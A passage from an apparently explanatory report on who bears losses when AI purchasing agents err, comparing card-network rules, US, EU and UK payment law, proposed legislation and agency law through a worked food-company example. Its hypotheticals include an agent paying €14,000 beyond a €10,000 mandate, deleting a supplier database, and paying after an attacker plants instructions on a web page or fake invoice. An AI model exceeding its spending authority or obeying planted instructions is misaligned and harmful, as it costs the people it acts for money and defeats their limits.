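On these figures, the food company should bear the loss, but the answer changes with the kind of mistake. If the agent misreads an order for 1,000 trays as 10,000, the vendor should bear the loss, because it can correct the fault once for all its customers. A €50,000 repair spread over 1,000 customers costs €50 each, and no customer could check every quantity for that amount. For the €14,000 payment that exceeded the mandate, the cheapest precaution is for the credential provider to compare the payment with the mandate's limit, so a provider that skipped this check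 should pay.

### The chip liability shift

The card industry has used a rule of this kind to change how people pay. A magnetic stripe holds the same data for every purchase, so a thief who copies it can make a working counterfeit card. A chip produces a new code for each purchase, which makes copied data far less useful. But a chip helps only if the bank puts it in the card and the shop has a terminal that reads it, and both cost money.

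Before the change, the bank that issued a card normally bore the loss from a counterfeit used in a shop, so shops had little reason to buy new terminals. The card networks then moved the loss to whichever side had not adopted chips. If the bank had issued a chip card and the shop could read only stripes, the shop's bank had to pay, and it generally passed the cost to the shop. The issuing bank paid in every other case, including when both sides had adopted chips or neither had.

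Visa and Mastercard introduced the rule within Europe in January 2005. The main networks applied it to shops in the United States from October 2015, but twice postponed the date for fuel pumps, eventually to April 2021, because pumps were expensive to replace. The networks did not need to order anyone to install a new terminal, and a small shop that saw few counterfeit cards could keep its old one and accept the risk.

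Wagman uses the shift as a precedent for AI agents. It is a good precedent for breaches of a mandate but a weaker one for errors within it. A network could decide a counterfeit claim by checking whether the card had a chip and whether the terminal could read it. A similar rule for agents could charge the loss to any party that failed to verify a mandate. That would settle the case of the €14,000 payment, but it would not help with the tray order, which every party could verify and the trays would still be useless. No single device prevents bad judgement, so there would be no equally simple test for such errors.

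### Proposals for agents

Wagman lists five parties that might bear the loss when an agent stays within its spending authority but departs from what the user wanted. They are the user whose instruction was ambiguous, the provider whose model misread it, the merchant whose own agent obtained worse terms for the buyer, the platform that ranked the options, and the payment provider. She argues that no rule currently assigns the loss among them, so every failure may become a dispute. She wants a rule set in advance, for example by asking who could prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Insurers could then price the risk.

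Her proposed duty of loyalty covers a different failure. If the vendor's agent chose the tray supplier because the supplier paid the vendor a commission, the vendor could have prevented the loss at no cost by declining the money.

Wagman doubts that the companies now writing payment protocols will settle liability, because each would prefer that someone else bear the loss. The chip shift fits this argument poorly, since private card networks wrote that rule. But the networks could impose it because they already had contracts with the banks on both sides. Nobody has comparable power over AI vendors, merchants and platforms together, so she may well be right about agents.

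Another possible rule would make the provider pay whenever its agent goes beyond what the user told it to do. An enforcement attorney from New York took this view, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). The attorney was speaking at a November 2026 conference held by The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks. This rule is simpler to apply than working out who could have prevented the loss at the lowest cost, because a court would only have to compare the action with the instructions. It also puts the loss on the party that can change the software. It doesn't help a user whose instructions left out something important.

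American Express has offered to bear some of these losses itself. In April 2026 it pledged to protect customers from erroneous purchases by AI agents registered with it, Fortune (2026) reported. The summary terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* describe a future benefit, with full terms to follow, and set several conditions:

- The customer must use an eligible US credit card that American Express issued.
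- The agent must be registered and connected to the company's developer kit.
- The agent must have sent American Express the customer's "authenticated purchase intent", a record of what the customer wanted and confirmed.
- The customer must first try to return the purchase, where that is possible.

American Express would cover an error if the purchase deviates from the recorded intent. It would reimburse the full price and other reasonable charges that resulted directly from the error. It may refuse a claim if the intent was subjective or impossible to verify, and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. It also reserves the right to change the terms at any time.

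The promise depends heavily on good records. In October American Express published a framework for capturing a customer's intent before the agent completes a purchase and preserving it throughout the transaction (Zerucha, 2026, *AMEX, Marqeta, Visa, PayPal Among Giants Announcing Fintech Products And Partnerships*). A card issuer that receives the intent early could refuse a purchase that departs from it, which is cheaper than refunding one. Merchants, issuers and networks do not routinely exchange this information. EMVCo's draft framework would let them see what a consumer authorised, according to *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (PYMNTS, 2026).

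The cover has barely been tested. Apetrei (2026) reported on 4 December, in *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders*, that American Express's first integration of this kind is with ChatGPT Wallet, where customers still confirm every purchase. If the recorded intent is the final order the customer has just approved, the purchase can hardly deviate from it. The cover will matter more once agents buy under mandates.

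### The AI AGENT Act

US Senator Mark Warner has proposed giving providers duties that no one could sign away. He released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act in June 2026 and introduced the bill, S. 5051, on 21 July. It has not become law. The Senate referred it the same day to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, where it was still pending when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine analysed it that summer.

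The June draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) would let people choose their own AI agent to act for them on large online platforms, defined as those with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in a month. The agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Four of the agent's duties in the draft directly concern losses.

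| Duty | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Care | Act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person in a similar position |
| Loyalty | Do not benefit the agent at the user's expense, cause reasonably foreseeable harm, or act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations |
| Records | Keep real-time records of actions and give them to the user on request |
| Passing on authority | Do not transfer authority to another party's agent without the user's express, specific and revocable permission; the second agent then owes the same duties |

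Neither a contract, nor terms of service, nor "any form of user consent" could waive or limit these duties, so a provider could not escape the duty of care by having users agree that the agent might be careless. A court would also have to ignore any inconsistent terms when deciding what the user could reasonably expect. In this respect the bill comes closest to the view that a signature should not settle responsibility.

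The draft does much less to decide who pays. The provider must take reasonable measures to make its agents comply, and a pattern of violations counts against it. The FTC could remove repeat offenders from the register, according to a summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026). It could also seek fines, counting each affected user as a separate violation. The draft lets users complain to the FTC but gives them no right to sue. The FTC might obtain refunds under its existing powers, but only if it took up the case.

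Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the draft bill does not allocate losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers when an agent acts without authority. The bill also doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user. It would, however, set up a working group of federal agencies to propose ways of preventing harm to businesses and the government from agents' fraud, misuse or "genuine mistake".

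The draft Act would do little for the food company. It covers dealings with large consumer platforms, and the company's agent mostly orders directly from trade suppliers. If the company ran its own agent on such a platform, the Act would treat the company as the provider, so the company would owe the provider's duties to itself.

### Who pays for the trays

Suppose the finance director's mandate allows the agent to buy "packaging for products we currently make". Nobody tells the agent that the company has dropped the product, the agent spends €9,600 on the trays, and the supplier refuses to take them back. Suppose also that the company paid with a card that qualifies for American Express's cover.

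Under the cheapest-preventer rule, the food company pays, because one message from the planning manager would have prevented the order. Under American Express's terms, the purchase deviates from the recorded intent, and the production records can confirm it. American Express would therefore refund the €9,600 if it accepted the wording of that intent as verifiable.

Under the New York attorney's rule, the vendor would probably bear the loss, because its software bought something the instructions did not allow. Small changes in the facts would again change who bears it.

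| Facts | Cheapest preventer | AI provider pays if software exceeds instructions | American Express's cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mandate mentions only suppliers and limits | Food company | Food company | Food company |
| It says "products we currently make", but nobody told the agent of the change | Food company | Vendor | American Express |
| It uses the same words, and the agent had received the news | Vendor | Vendor | American Express |

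Two of the three rules therefore depend on what the finance director wrote, though under neither does it matter whether she signed in advance or at the time. The words "products we currently make" are worth €9,600 to the company. The cheapest-preventer rule depends less on drafting, but applying it means finding out who knew what and estimating what each precaution would have cost, which could easily take more than €9,600 of lawyers' time. A workable version would have to assign liability for whole classes of mistake, as the card networks did for counterfeits, even though the loss would sometimes fall on the wrong party.

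### Unstated wishes, careless users and higher prices

Providers can fairly object that they should not pay for failing to meet preferences they could not have known. In Davis Wright Tremaine's example, a customer who asks for "a good hotel in New York" may get a far more expensive room than they expected. Goodman (2026), a law professor, notes in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* that people weigh price against quality, status and ethics, and may leave the agent to infer how much each matters. Goodman adds that a plausible but mistaken inference may be hard to distinguish from an agent favouring its own provider. A provider could then have to pay for an honest mistake as if its agent had been disloyal, or could excuse real disloyalty as a mistake.

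This is a strong objection to making vendors pay for every disappointing outcome, but it is weaker where the agent could have asked the buyer first. Here, asking would have cost a few euros. Although the vendor could not know that the food company had dropped a product, it could know that trays made for one product are useless without it and that the supplier would not take them back.

Users may also become careless if someone else pays for their losses, which economists call moral hazard. In the first example, the planning manager's €500 of work prevents €15,360 of losses a year. If the vendor refunds every loss, the company saves nothing by doing the work. But the work is worthwhile if the company bears more than about 3.3% of the losses, since 3.3% of €15,360 is roughly €500. A vendor could therefore refund 90% and still leave the company with a clear reason to keep its list current. These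 figures can't show how much insured users of AI agents actually relax, which would have to be measured.

Finally, a vendor that bears losses will charge for them. If one payment in 200 is wrong and the company can recover nothing, the 1,300 payments under the mandate lose about €26,000 on average. A vendor that refunded all of it would have to charge roughly that much more. The food company would be no worse off on average, because it would otherwise lose the €26,000 itself. The vendor could then increase its profit by reducing errors. But a more careful customer with half the error rate would be overcharged unless the vendor adjusted its price to each customer's record. When Fortune asked Luke Gebb, American Express's head of innovation, about the cost of covering agents' errors, he replied that agents would improve over time, which may be true but doesn't address who pays for the errors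 until then.

Unlike most consumers, a business can negotiate over this. Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to have their contracts with agent suppliers address liability, security, logging and notice of incidents. The food company might ask its vendor to bear 90% of losses from orders outside the written purpose, up to a yearly maximum, and agree in return to keep the production list up to date. The contract matters even more for actions that are not purchases. If the agent deletes the supplier database, there is no card issuer to cover the loss, and the company will probably have to seek the cost of rebuilding the records from the vendor or its own insurer.

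## Who bears the loss when an agent's payment goes wrong

When an agent's payment goes wrong, payment law determines who bears the loss first, whatever the food company has agreed with its vendor. Nearly all of this law is older than AI agents. The outcome depends mainly on how the money moved and whether the payer is a consumer or a business. Whoever bears the loss first may still recover it from someone else. For example, a company that can't get €9,600 back from its bank can pursue the vendor under their contract.

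*Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a note to clients from the law firm Goodwin, separates two kinds of dispute. According to the note, US law is largely settled on disputes between a user and their bank. A user who gives payment credentials to another party, human or AI, is responsible for the payments that party makes, unless the user had told the bank that the permission had ended or the bank broke its own security procedures. The statutes don't settle who is liable in a dispute between the user and the agent's provider, so liability depends on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

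### Debit and credit cards in the United States

Regulation E protects US consumers who pay by debit card or by electronic transfer from a bank account. A transfer is unauthorised if someone else initiated it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. But if the consumer gave that person the card, the password or some other means of access, the person's transfers generally count as authorised, even those that go beyond what the consumer allowed, until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers.

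FBT Gibbons, another US law firm, gives the example of a consumer who asks an agent to buy a replacement filter, and the agent buys the wrong one at double the price. She probably can't dispute the payment as unauthorised, because she gave the agent access to the account. The same seems to be true if she had also signed a mandate with a $40 limit and the agent paid $80, because the agent still had that access. She would also bear the loss if she had looked at the $80 order and approved it herself. With a debit card, then, whether she signs in advance or approves the order itself makes little difference to who bears the loss.

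She is unlikely to avoid the exception by arguing that it refers to a "person" and a computer program isn't one. If the software is just her tool, she made the transfer herself. If the company that runs the software is the person she gave access to, the exception applies to that company.

Cancelling a mandate in the agent's app may not protect her, because the notice has to reach her bank. The agent may also be able to spend far more than its task requires. In its report on the November conference where the New York attorney spoke, PYMNTS noted that a shopping assignment could give software more access to a bank account than the purchase needs.

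A consumer is much better protected against a thief. If someone steals her debit card details and takes money from her account, she loses at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning of the theft, and at most $500 if she takes longer. She can lose more only if she fails to report the theft within 60 days of receiving a statement that shows it and the thief keeps taking money. The rule also protects people who are tricked into giving a fraudster the means to access their accounts. How it applies when an attacker plants instructions on a web page and the consumer's own agent makes the payment is unclear. The bank can argue that the payment came from software she had given access to, while she can argue that the attacker initiated it using access gained by fraud.

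Credit cards come under Regulation Z, which has a broader test of authority. A payment is authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, and Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. A merchant who receives valid card details from an agent has little reason to suspect that the cardholder set a $40 limit. If the payment was unauthorised, the cardholder is liable for at most $50.

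Regulation Z also lets consumers dispute a charge for something they did not accept, or that the seller did not deliver as agreed, by writing to the card issuer within 60 days of the statement. The issuer must resolve the dispute within 90 days. If the consumer wins, the merchant normally bears the loss, because the issuer recovers the money through a chargeback, the card networks' procedure for reversing a disputed payment.

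This right works well when a filter never arrives, but badly when the filter arrives exactly as the agent ordered it, because the seller did what it agreed to do. Goodwin gives a harder example, in which an agent books a connecting flight that meets every specification but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The ticket is useless even if the airline runs both flights on time.

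The lawyers nevertheless expect consumers who dislike an agent's choice to describe it as a failed delivery. A consumer who signed a mandate for "a replacement filter" also has a plausible argument that the agent went outside it, whereas one who approved a picture of the filter and its price does not. The legal test is the same for both, but the mandate exposes the merchant to more disputes. Large merchants can pass this risk to the agent's provider by contract, but small ones often can't. A merchant with too many chargebacks may have to pay penalties or lose its payment processor.

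### Article 4A and the company's key

Businesses get much less of this protection. Regulation E covers only consumer accounts. The $50 limit in Regulation Z also applies to business credit cards, but an organisation with ten or more employee cards from one issuer may agree to more liability. The right to dispute rejected goods applies only to consumer credit.

If the food company paid its suppliers by transfer from a US bank account, its position would depend on Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in substantially the same form. Article 4A governs payment orders, the instructions that a customer gives a bank to send money. When a company denies that it made an order, the inquiry has up to three steps:

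1. Did the company authorise the order under the law of agency? If so, the order binds it.
2. If not, had the company and the bank agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure? The order still binds the company if the bank proves that it acted in good faith and followed both the procedure and any written restrictions from the company.
3. Can the company prove that the culprit was not someone it had trusted with payments, and did not get in through its systems or with information from a source it controlled? If it can, the loss returns to the bank.

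Suppose the company registers the agent key with its bank, and they agree that the security procedure is to check for a valid signature from that key. An intruder copies the key from the company's server and sends €50,000 abroad. The bank checks the signature, finds it valid and pays. The company never authorised the payment, but it fails at the third step because the key came from its own server, even if it had protected that server carefully.

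The result is the same if the intruder steals the finance director's key and signs a single payment with it. If the key leaked from the bank, the bank would bear the loss. If it leaked from a vendor that stores the key for the company, an arrangement Article 4A's drafters did not have in mind in 1989, a court would have to decide whether the vendor's servers were a source the company controlled.

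False bank details in an invoice are even worse for the company, because its own system sent the order and nobody broke the security procedure. The receiving bank may also rely on the account number alone, provided it doesn't know that the name and number belong to different people. If the finance director signs such a payment herself, she has authorised it, and the company again bears the loss first.

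Who bears the loss from the €14,000 payment depends on where the company recorded its limit. If the limit appears only in the mandate that the company's own program checks, the bank receives a valid signature and may charge the company's account. But if the company had instructed the bank in writing to refuse any order above €10,000 signed with the agent key, a bank that paid €14,000 could not rely on the security procedure. The bank would also struggle to argue that the agent had apparent authority, because it knew about the limit. The company should therefore give its bank the most important limits in the mandate, in a form the bank has agreed to enforce.

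The American case *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* shows how a human approval step can affect who bears the loss. The bank had offered a Missouri company a procedure in which a second employee had to approve each wire transfer, and the company declined it in writing. In 2010 thieves used malware to get into the company's account and sent $440,000 to Cyprus. A federal appeals court decided in 2014 that the company had to bear the loss because the procedure it had refused was reasonable for a customer of its kind.

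The food company could be in the same position. If its bank offers to send large payments to the finance director's phone for approval, and the company refuses so that the agent can work overnight, the company may not succeed in arguing that the remaining procedure was too weak. This is the clearest way that choosing a mandate can change who pays under Article 4A, and it can happen even if the company never discusses AI agents with its bank.

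*Patco v. People's United Bank* shows that more frequent checks are not always better. In 2009 thieves used a Maine building company's login details to order transfers of about $589,000, of which the bank blocked or recovered about $243,000. The bank had lowered the amount that triggered its security questions to $1, so the customer had to answer them for nearly every payment, which gave malware more chances to record the answers. The bank's software had also flagged the payments as very risky, but nobody acted on the warnings. In 2012 a federal appeals court held that the bank's security procedure as a whole was not commercially reasonable.

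A court judging a procedure considers the size, type and frequency of the payments that the bank knows the customer normally makes. The company therefore has good reason to tell its bank what payments the agent normally makes. A bank that accepted 150 payments of the maximum amount within a few minutes would then find it harder to defend a procedure that did not account for the change.

### Visa and Mastercard

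Card payments also come under the card networks' own rules. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates Visa's framework for agent purchases to 18 April 2026. According to Goodwin, Visa requires a provider of agent payments to register with the network, verify the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user has permitted, and keep records. The agent must pay with a token issued for the purpose.

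*When the first agent purchase gets disputed*, a commentary from the AI agent company TinyFish, quotes the rules' liability clause, which makes the cardholder responsible for the agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". The rules also require payment instructions defined by the cardholder, an acknowledgement of the cardholder's responsibility, and retention of the order confirmation for 120 days.

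On its face, this clause treats the two kinds of signature the same. If the food company used a Visa card, it would be responsible for the trays whether the finance director signed the order or the agent bought them under her mandate. The €14,000 payment is harder, because the company is responsible for it as if it had made the payment itself, yet the provider was supposed to enforce the €10,000 limit. A sensible reading is that the company pays its card bill and then claims against the provider. Goodwin notes that a provider that complies with network rules will probably avoid network fines, but a customer can still bring a claim against it for breach of contract or for exceeding its authority.

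Network rules are contracts with banks and other payment firms, so they can't remove the rights that Regulation Z or European law gives consumers. But they do determine how a bank can recover money from a merchant. TinyFish's mid-2026 commentary, *The chargeback form has no box for this*, explains that neither Visa nor Mastercard had a public dispute code for agents, so a cardholder who denied authorizing an agent's online purchase still had to use the existing category for purchases made without the physical card.

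In the case of the trays, the card was valid, the supplier sent what the agent ordered, and the order stayed within the spending limit, so neither fraud nor non-delivery describes what happened. The published dispute guides have no field for the contents of a mandate and no category of evidence for how the agent interpreted it. The 120-day retention period could also be too short for some purchases, since a family that books a summer holiday in January may not discover the problem until July.

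Mastercard's position is less explicit. As of April 2026, its public transaction rules did not mention agents, according to FBT Gibbons. Mastercard dealt with agents through products such as Agent Pay, its service for purchases by registered agents, and a separate framework for merchants that accept agents. Readers must therefore infer who bears the loss on an agent's Mastercard payment from rules about stored cards, authentication and disputes.

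Those older rules divide payments into two types. In a cardholder-initiated payment, a person takes part at the time. In a merchant-initiated payment, such as a monthly subscription, the merchant charges a stored card under earlier permission and links the charge to a first payment that the cardholder authenticated. A payment made by an agent under a mandate fits neither type, because no person takes part at the time and, if the supplier is new, there is no first payment to link the charge to.

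When a cardholder authenticates an online purchase, the card networks usually move the fraud loss from the merchant to the bank that issued the card. An agent in a data centre can't pass the usual authentication test, because it produces none of the typing or device signals that the bank's software expects and can't receive a code by text message. If the merchant accepts the purchase without authentication, it generally keeps the risk. A signature on each action can therefore move the loss to the bank, but a mandate signed in advance may do so only if the network recognises that signature as authentication.

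Visa's European programme provides that link with passkeys. In July 2026 Visa announced live agent purchases at four merchants, with more than 30 participating card issuers. Visa says each purchase is linked to a verified user and "their explicit instruction". That phrase could describe an order the user has just seen or an instruction given days earlier, and the difference matters if the user disputes the purchase.

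All of this assumes that the agent pays by card. Coinbase's x402 system, which has no chargebacks, lets software pay websites instantly in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. Some stablecoin issuers can freeze or reverse a transfer, but usually only when a court or the authorities ask, FBT Gibbons notes. An agent free to choose the means of payment can therefore give up the payer's dispute rights without anyone having decided to. The finance director could prevent this with a constraint that lists the permitted means of payment.

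### Consent and proof in the European Union

Under the EU's 2015 payment services directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. The payer may consent to one payment or to a series, so a mandate can count as consent if the bank's contract provides for it. Authentication is harder to apply to agents. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) notes that no current EU or UK rule explicitly contemplates authentication by anything other than a human. One workaround is to give the agent a token, limited in time and scope, which confirms that the user has already passed authentication.

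If a consumer denies authorising a payment, the bank must prove that the payment was authenticated, accurately recorded and free of technical faults. Even then, a record that someone used the consumer's card or key doesn't necessarily prove that the consumer agreed. Under Article 4A, by contrast, a valid signature can bind a company that never agreed. A consumer's bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. A consumer whose card or key was stolen bears at most €50, unless they were fraudulent or grossly negligent. If the bank did not require strong authentication, the consumer bears nothing unless they acted fraudulently.

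The directive allows a bank and a business customer to agree that the rules on proof, the €50 limit and the refund right for unexpectedly large charges don't apply. The bank must still refund unauthorised payments, but this protects a company less if it has agreed to treat every valid signature as its own. A company therefore can't know who would bear a loss from a stolen agent key without reading its contract with its bank.

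That contract also affects the €14,000 payment. The directive lets a payer and a bank agree on spending limits for a particular means of payment. If the company agreed a €10,000 limit for the agent key with the bank, the bank will struggle to show that the company consented to more. If the limit is only in the company's mandate, the bank can argue that the company registered the key. It is unsettled whether a larger payment is unauthorised when the company consented only to payments up to €10,000, in a document the bank never saw.

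For consumers, one rule in European law does make the time of signing important. A payer can reclaim an authorised payment initiated by or through the payee, such as a card payment, if the authorisation did not specify the exact amount and the charge exceeds what the payer could reasonably have expected, given their past spending, the contract and the circumstances. The payer has eight weeks to ask. The bank then has ten business days to refund the full amount or give reasons for refusing, and it may require the payer to prove both conditions.

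Suppose a consumer who usually pays about €60 for printer ink signs a mandate that lets an agent reorder it by card, and the agent pays €190. If the consumer had approved the €190 order directly, the authorisation would have stated the exact amount and the right would not apply. Under the mandate, the consumer can at least argue that it does. But in AP2's autonomous mode, the agent signs a closed mandate for exactly €190 before the card is charged. The bank can argue that this closed mandate was the authorisation, while the consumer can argue that the only authorisation a human gave left the amount open. The directive does not resolve this, since its drafters assumed that the payer and the signer were the same.

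The consumer's own limit may also defeat the claim. Someone who set a maximum of €200 will struggle to argue that a €190 charge was unexpected, and would have a stronger case for a refund with no maximum at all. A careful mandate prevents more losses overall, but here it gives the bank evidence against the consumer. The refund right also covers only the amount, so it does not help a consumer who receives the wrong ink at the usual price. Nor does it help one who pays by a bank transfer that the agent started.

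When an agent buys the wrong goods, consumers can more often rely on their general right to cancel an online purchase from a business within 14 days of delivery. They don't have to give a reason, so it doesn't matter who chose the goods or when anyone signed. The right doesn't cover goods made to order, or flights and hotel rooms for fixed dates, which are among the purchases where an agent is most likely to make an expensive mistake. The food company doesn't have this right because it is not a consumer.

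Direct debits are simpler. Under the core scheme, a consumer can get an unconditional refund within eight weeks, or within 13 months if they never authorised the debit. If the agent agreed to a direct debit with an electricity supplier, a consumer could therefore reverse the charge, but the food company would have to pay it under the business scheme.

Under the directive, a bank that pays the account number on the order has carried it out correctly, even if an intruder supplied the number and it belongs to a criminal. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number before a euro transfer and warn the payer if it doesn't. A business that submits payments in batches may opt out of this check. The warning is more likely to be ignored when an agent is paying, because the software might click through it like any routine message.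 The company should keep the check switched on and have its signing program stop any payment that fails it.

These rules remain in force until the new Payment Services Regulation applies. That regulation would make certain technical providers liable, up to the value of each affected payment, if they fail to support strong authentication. Those providers could include a vendor that runs a trusted surface, so the vendor could bear part of the loss caused by a faulty approval screen.

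### The United Kingdom

The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 implemented the same directive, so consent, proof and the eight-week refund right work much the same way, with a limit of £35 instead of €50. The UK has since added a rule on authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money. In most cases, the payer's bank or payment firm must reimburse a consumer up to £85,000, and the firm that received the money pays half of the reimbursement.

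Freshfields suggests that regulators might extend the rule by analogy to fraud through agents. If they did, banks could face large losses, because an agent can authorise payments so quickly. For now, it could matter whether the consumer approved the payment or signed a mandate in advance. A consumer who looks at a fake invoice and approves it has plainly been tricked. If an agent reads the invoice and pays it under a mandate, the consumer may never have seen it. The loss is the same, but a bank could argue that the rule does not cover it because the consumer was not the one tricked. The food company would be outside the rule either way, because the only businesses it protects are very small ones.

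On 14 July 2026 the government opened a consultation on changing these regulations. In HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), the government accepts that the regulations predate AI and "may not fully facilitate" its use by agents. It asks whether the provisions on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need updating, but does not propose an answer. Pinsent Masons' *‘High’ priority to establish agentic payment protocols, says UK Treasury* (2026) reports that the government wants the legal questions addressed as a priority.

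Two of the Treasury's other plans could matter as much as the question on liability. The government has committed to revoking the detailed rules on strong authentication so that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the financial regulator, can write rules based on outcomes. The FCA could then accept a mandate with good safeguards where the present rules expect a person to approve each payment. The Treasury also intends to give payment firms a right to set up a series of varying payments from a customer's account. One option is to require the customer's bank to let the firm lodge a payment mandate with it. The bank could then check each payment against the mandate and would struggle to claim that it did not know the limit.

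Businesses have a direct interest in who bears the loss. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* gives the example of an agent told to pay every supplier invoice that matches an approved purchase order, which is close to the food company's arrangement. The law firm adds that the government's plan for AI in financial services calls uncertainty over liability, consent and fraud a material barrier to adoption.

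Firms had until 6 October to reply, according to Linklaters' *UK to future proof payment services*. The Payments Association's industry timeline, *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, had forecast a Treasury response in the last quarter of 2026. The 2017 regulations apply until the government changes them.

### Three failures under each signature

The table applies these rules to the three test payments. The entries for the company hold if it paid by bank transfer, the bank followed the agreed security procedure, and the supplier will not take the goods back. "Unsettled" means the existing rules give no clear answer.

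| Failure | Signature | Who bears a business's loss first | How a consumer's position differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error within the mandate: €9,600 of useless trays | Per-action | The company | EU and UK consumers can return most online purchases within 14 days. US credit card users can dispute goods that are not as agreed. |
| | Mandate | The company | The same rights apply. An EU or UK consumer may also reclaim an unexpectedly large card charge. Unsettled: whether the agent's signature fixes the amount and ends that right. |
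| Breach of the mandate: €14,000 against a limit of €10,000 | Per-action | The company, because the finance director approved the amount | The consumer, who also approved the amount |
| | Mandate | The bank, if it had agreed to enforce the limit; otherwise probably the company. Unsettled in the EU and UK if the bank never saw the limit. | With a US debit card, generally the consumer. With a US credit card, probably the consumer. In the EU and UK, the bank must prove consent. Unsettled: whether a valid agent key proves it. |
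| Intruder's payment | Per-action | The company, if the finance director approved false bank details. If someone stole her key from the company, the company in the US; in the EU and UK, it depends on the bank contract. | A UK bank usually reimburses a consumer who was tricked, up to £85,000. If someone stole the key, the bank bears most of the loss in all three places, provided the consumer reports it promptly. |
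| | Mandate | The company, if the intruder tricked the agent. If someone stole the agent key from the company, the result is the same as for the finance director's key. | The bank bears most of the loss from a stolen key. Unsettled: who pays if the intruder tricked the consumer's agent. |

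## What the organisation and its senior signatory answer for

The payment rules determine who bears a loss once money has left the account, but a company can owe a supplier money before it pays anything. Suppose the agent places the €14,000 order on 30 days' credit. When the invoice falls due, the credential provider compares it with the €10,000 limit and refuses the payment. The refusal doesn't cancel the order, so if the order binds the company, the supplier can still sue for the price of the goods it delivered. A company that buys on credit should therefore have its signing program check the limits before the agent places an order as well as before it pays.

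Contract and agency law determine whether the order binds the company. Whether the finance director must answer for it personally depends on company law, her employment contract and, in some industries, a regulator.

### The agent as the company's tool

The agent can't bear any of the responsibility. Software has no legal personhood in the United States, so it can't own property or owe money, and a court can't order it to pay damages (PYMNTS, *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes*, 2026). In a 2024 Canadian case, Air Canada argued unsuccessfully that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, *Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). Since January 2026, a California statute has prevented defendants from blaming software they built, adapted or used (CPI, *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?*, 2026).

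For contracts, US law treats the agent as a tool of whoever uses it. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14 of the Act, two parties' programs can make a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions (Massachusetts Legislature, *Section 14*). The drafters reasoned that the intention a contract needs comes from programming and using the machine. A company that sets an agent to buy packaging therefore shows that it intends to honour the orders.

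The Act covers sales of goods but not bank transfers, which come under Article 4A. So if US law governs the order for the wrong trays, the order is a contract even though nobody at the food company saw it, and it is just as binding as if the finance director had signed it herself.

Section 14 helps less when the software does something its user had ruled out. The drafters assumed in 1999 that a program could act only within its preset programming. They foresaw that later programs might act autonomously, and left the courts to adapt the definition. The federal E-SIGN Act, which also applies in New York, upholds contracts made by software only if the software's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Neither statute specifies when an order that breaches the company's mandate is attributable to the company.

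If a court treats the agent strictly as a tool, the €14,000 order binds the company, because people are generally responsible for what their tools do, whatever they intended. If the court instead compares the agent with a human buyer, whether the order binds the company depends on apparent authority.

### What the supplier could see

The UK Supreme Court's *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023) sets out the English test for apparent authority. An outsider may hold the principal to a deal if the principal represented that the agent had authority and the outsider reasonably relied on this. The principal can make that representation just by putting the agent in a job that normally carries that authority. The outsider loses this protection if they made no inquiries when a reasonable person would have.

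The representation that an agent has authority has to come from the company. An agent can't create authority by writing "I am authorised to spend €14,000" to a supplier, just as a human buyer can't create it by claiming to have it. But under AP2 the supplier also receives an open checkout mandate signed by the finance director. The €10,000 limit is in the payment mandate, which the supplier doesn't see, so the supplier holds a signed statement that the agent may order from it, and that statement gives no maximum. The company would find it hard to argue later that the supplier should have guessed there was a limit.

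*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that computer scientists have worked hard on making agents do what their users want, but have given too little thought to outsiders who deal with them. The evidence here supports that criticism.

The company can strengthen its position by sending its suppliers the agent's limits. A supplier that has read that orders above €10,000 need the finance director's signature can't reasonably rely on a €14,000 order from the agent alone. If it doesn't check with her first, it takes the risk that she will disown the order. Disclosing the limit reveals little about what the company would pay for particular goods, provided the same limit applies to every supplier.

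Telling suppliers about a limit works only if they can check it. No supplier can tell whether the agent has already spent €1.5 million with others that week, so telling them about the weekly limit would probably achieve nothing. The company also has to act consistently with its notice, because suppliers may infer authority from larger invoices it has paid without comment. It has to tell them, too, when it lowers the limit or cancels the mandate.

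### Quoine v B2C2

Courts have seldom had to decide what happens when two programs make a contract that no person would have made, but the Singapore Court of Appeal did so in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the offers on it. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but failed to make the necessary changes to the program that collected prices from other exchanges. The program stopped placing new offers, and the existing ones dwindled over the next six days. The exchange's software used the few remaining offers to calculate that two customers who had borrowed the cryptocurrency ether might be unable to repay it. It then automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

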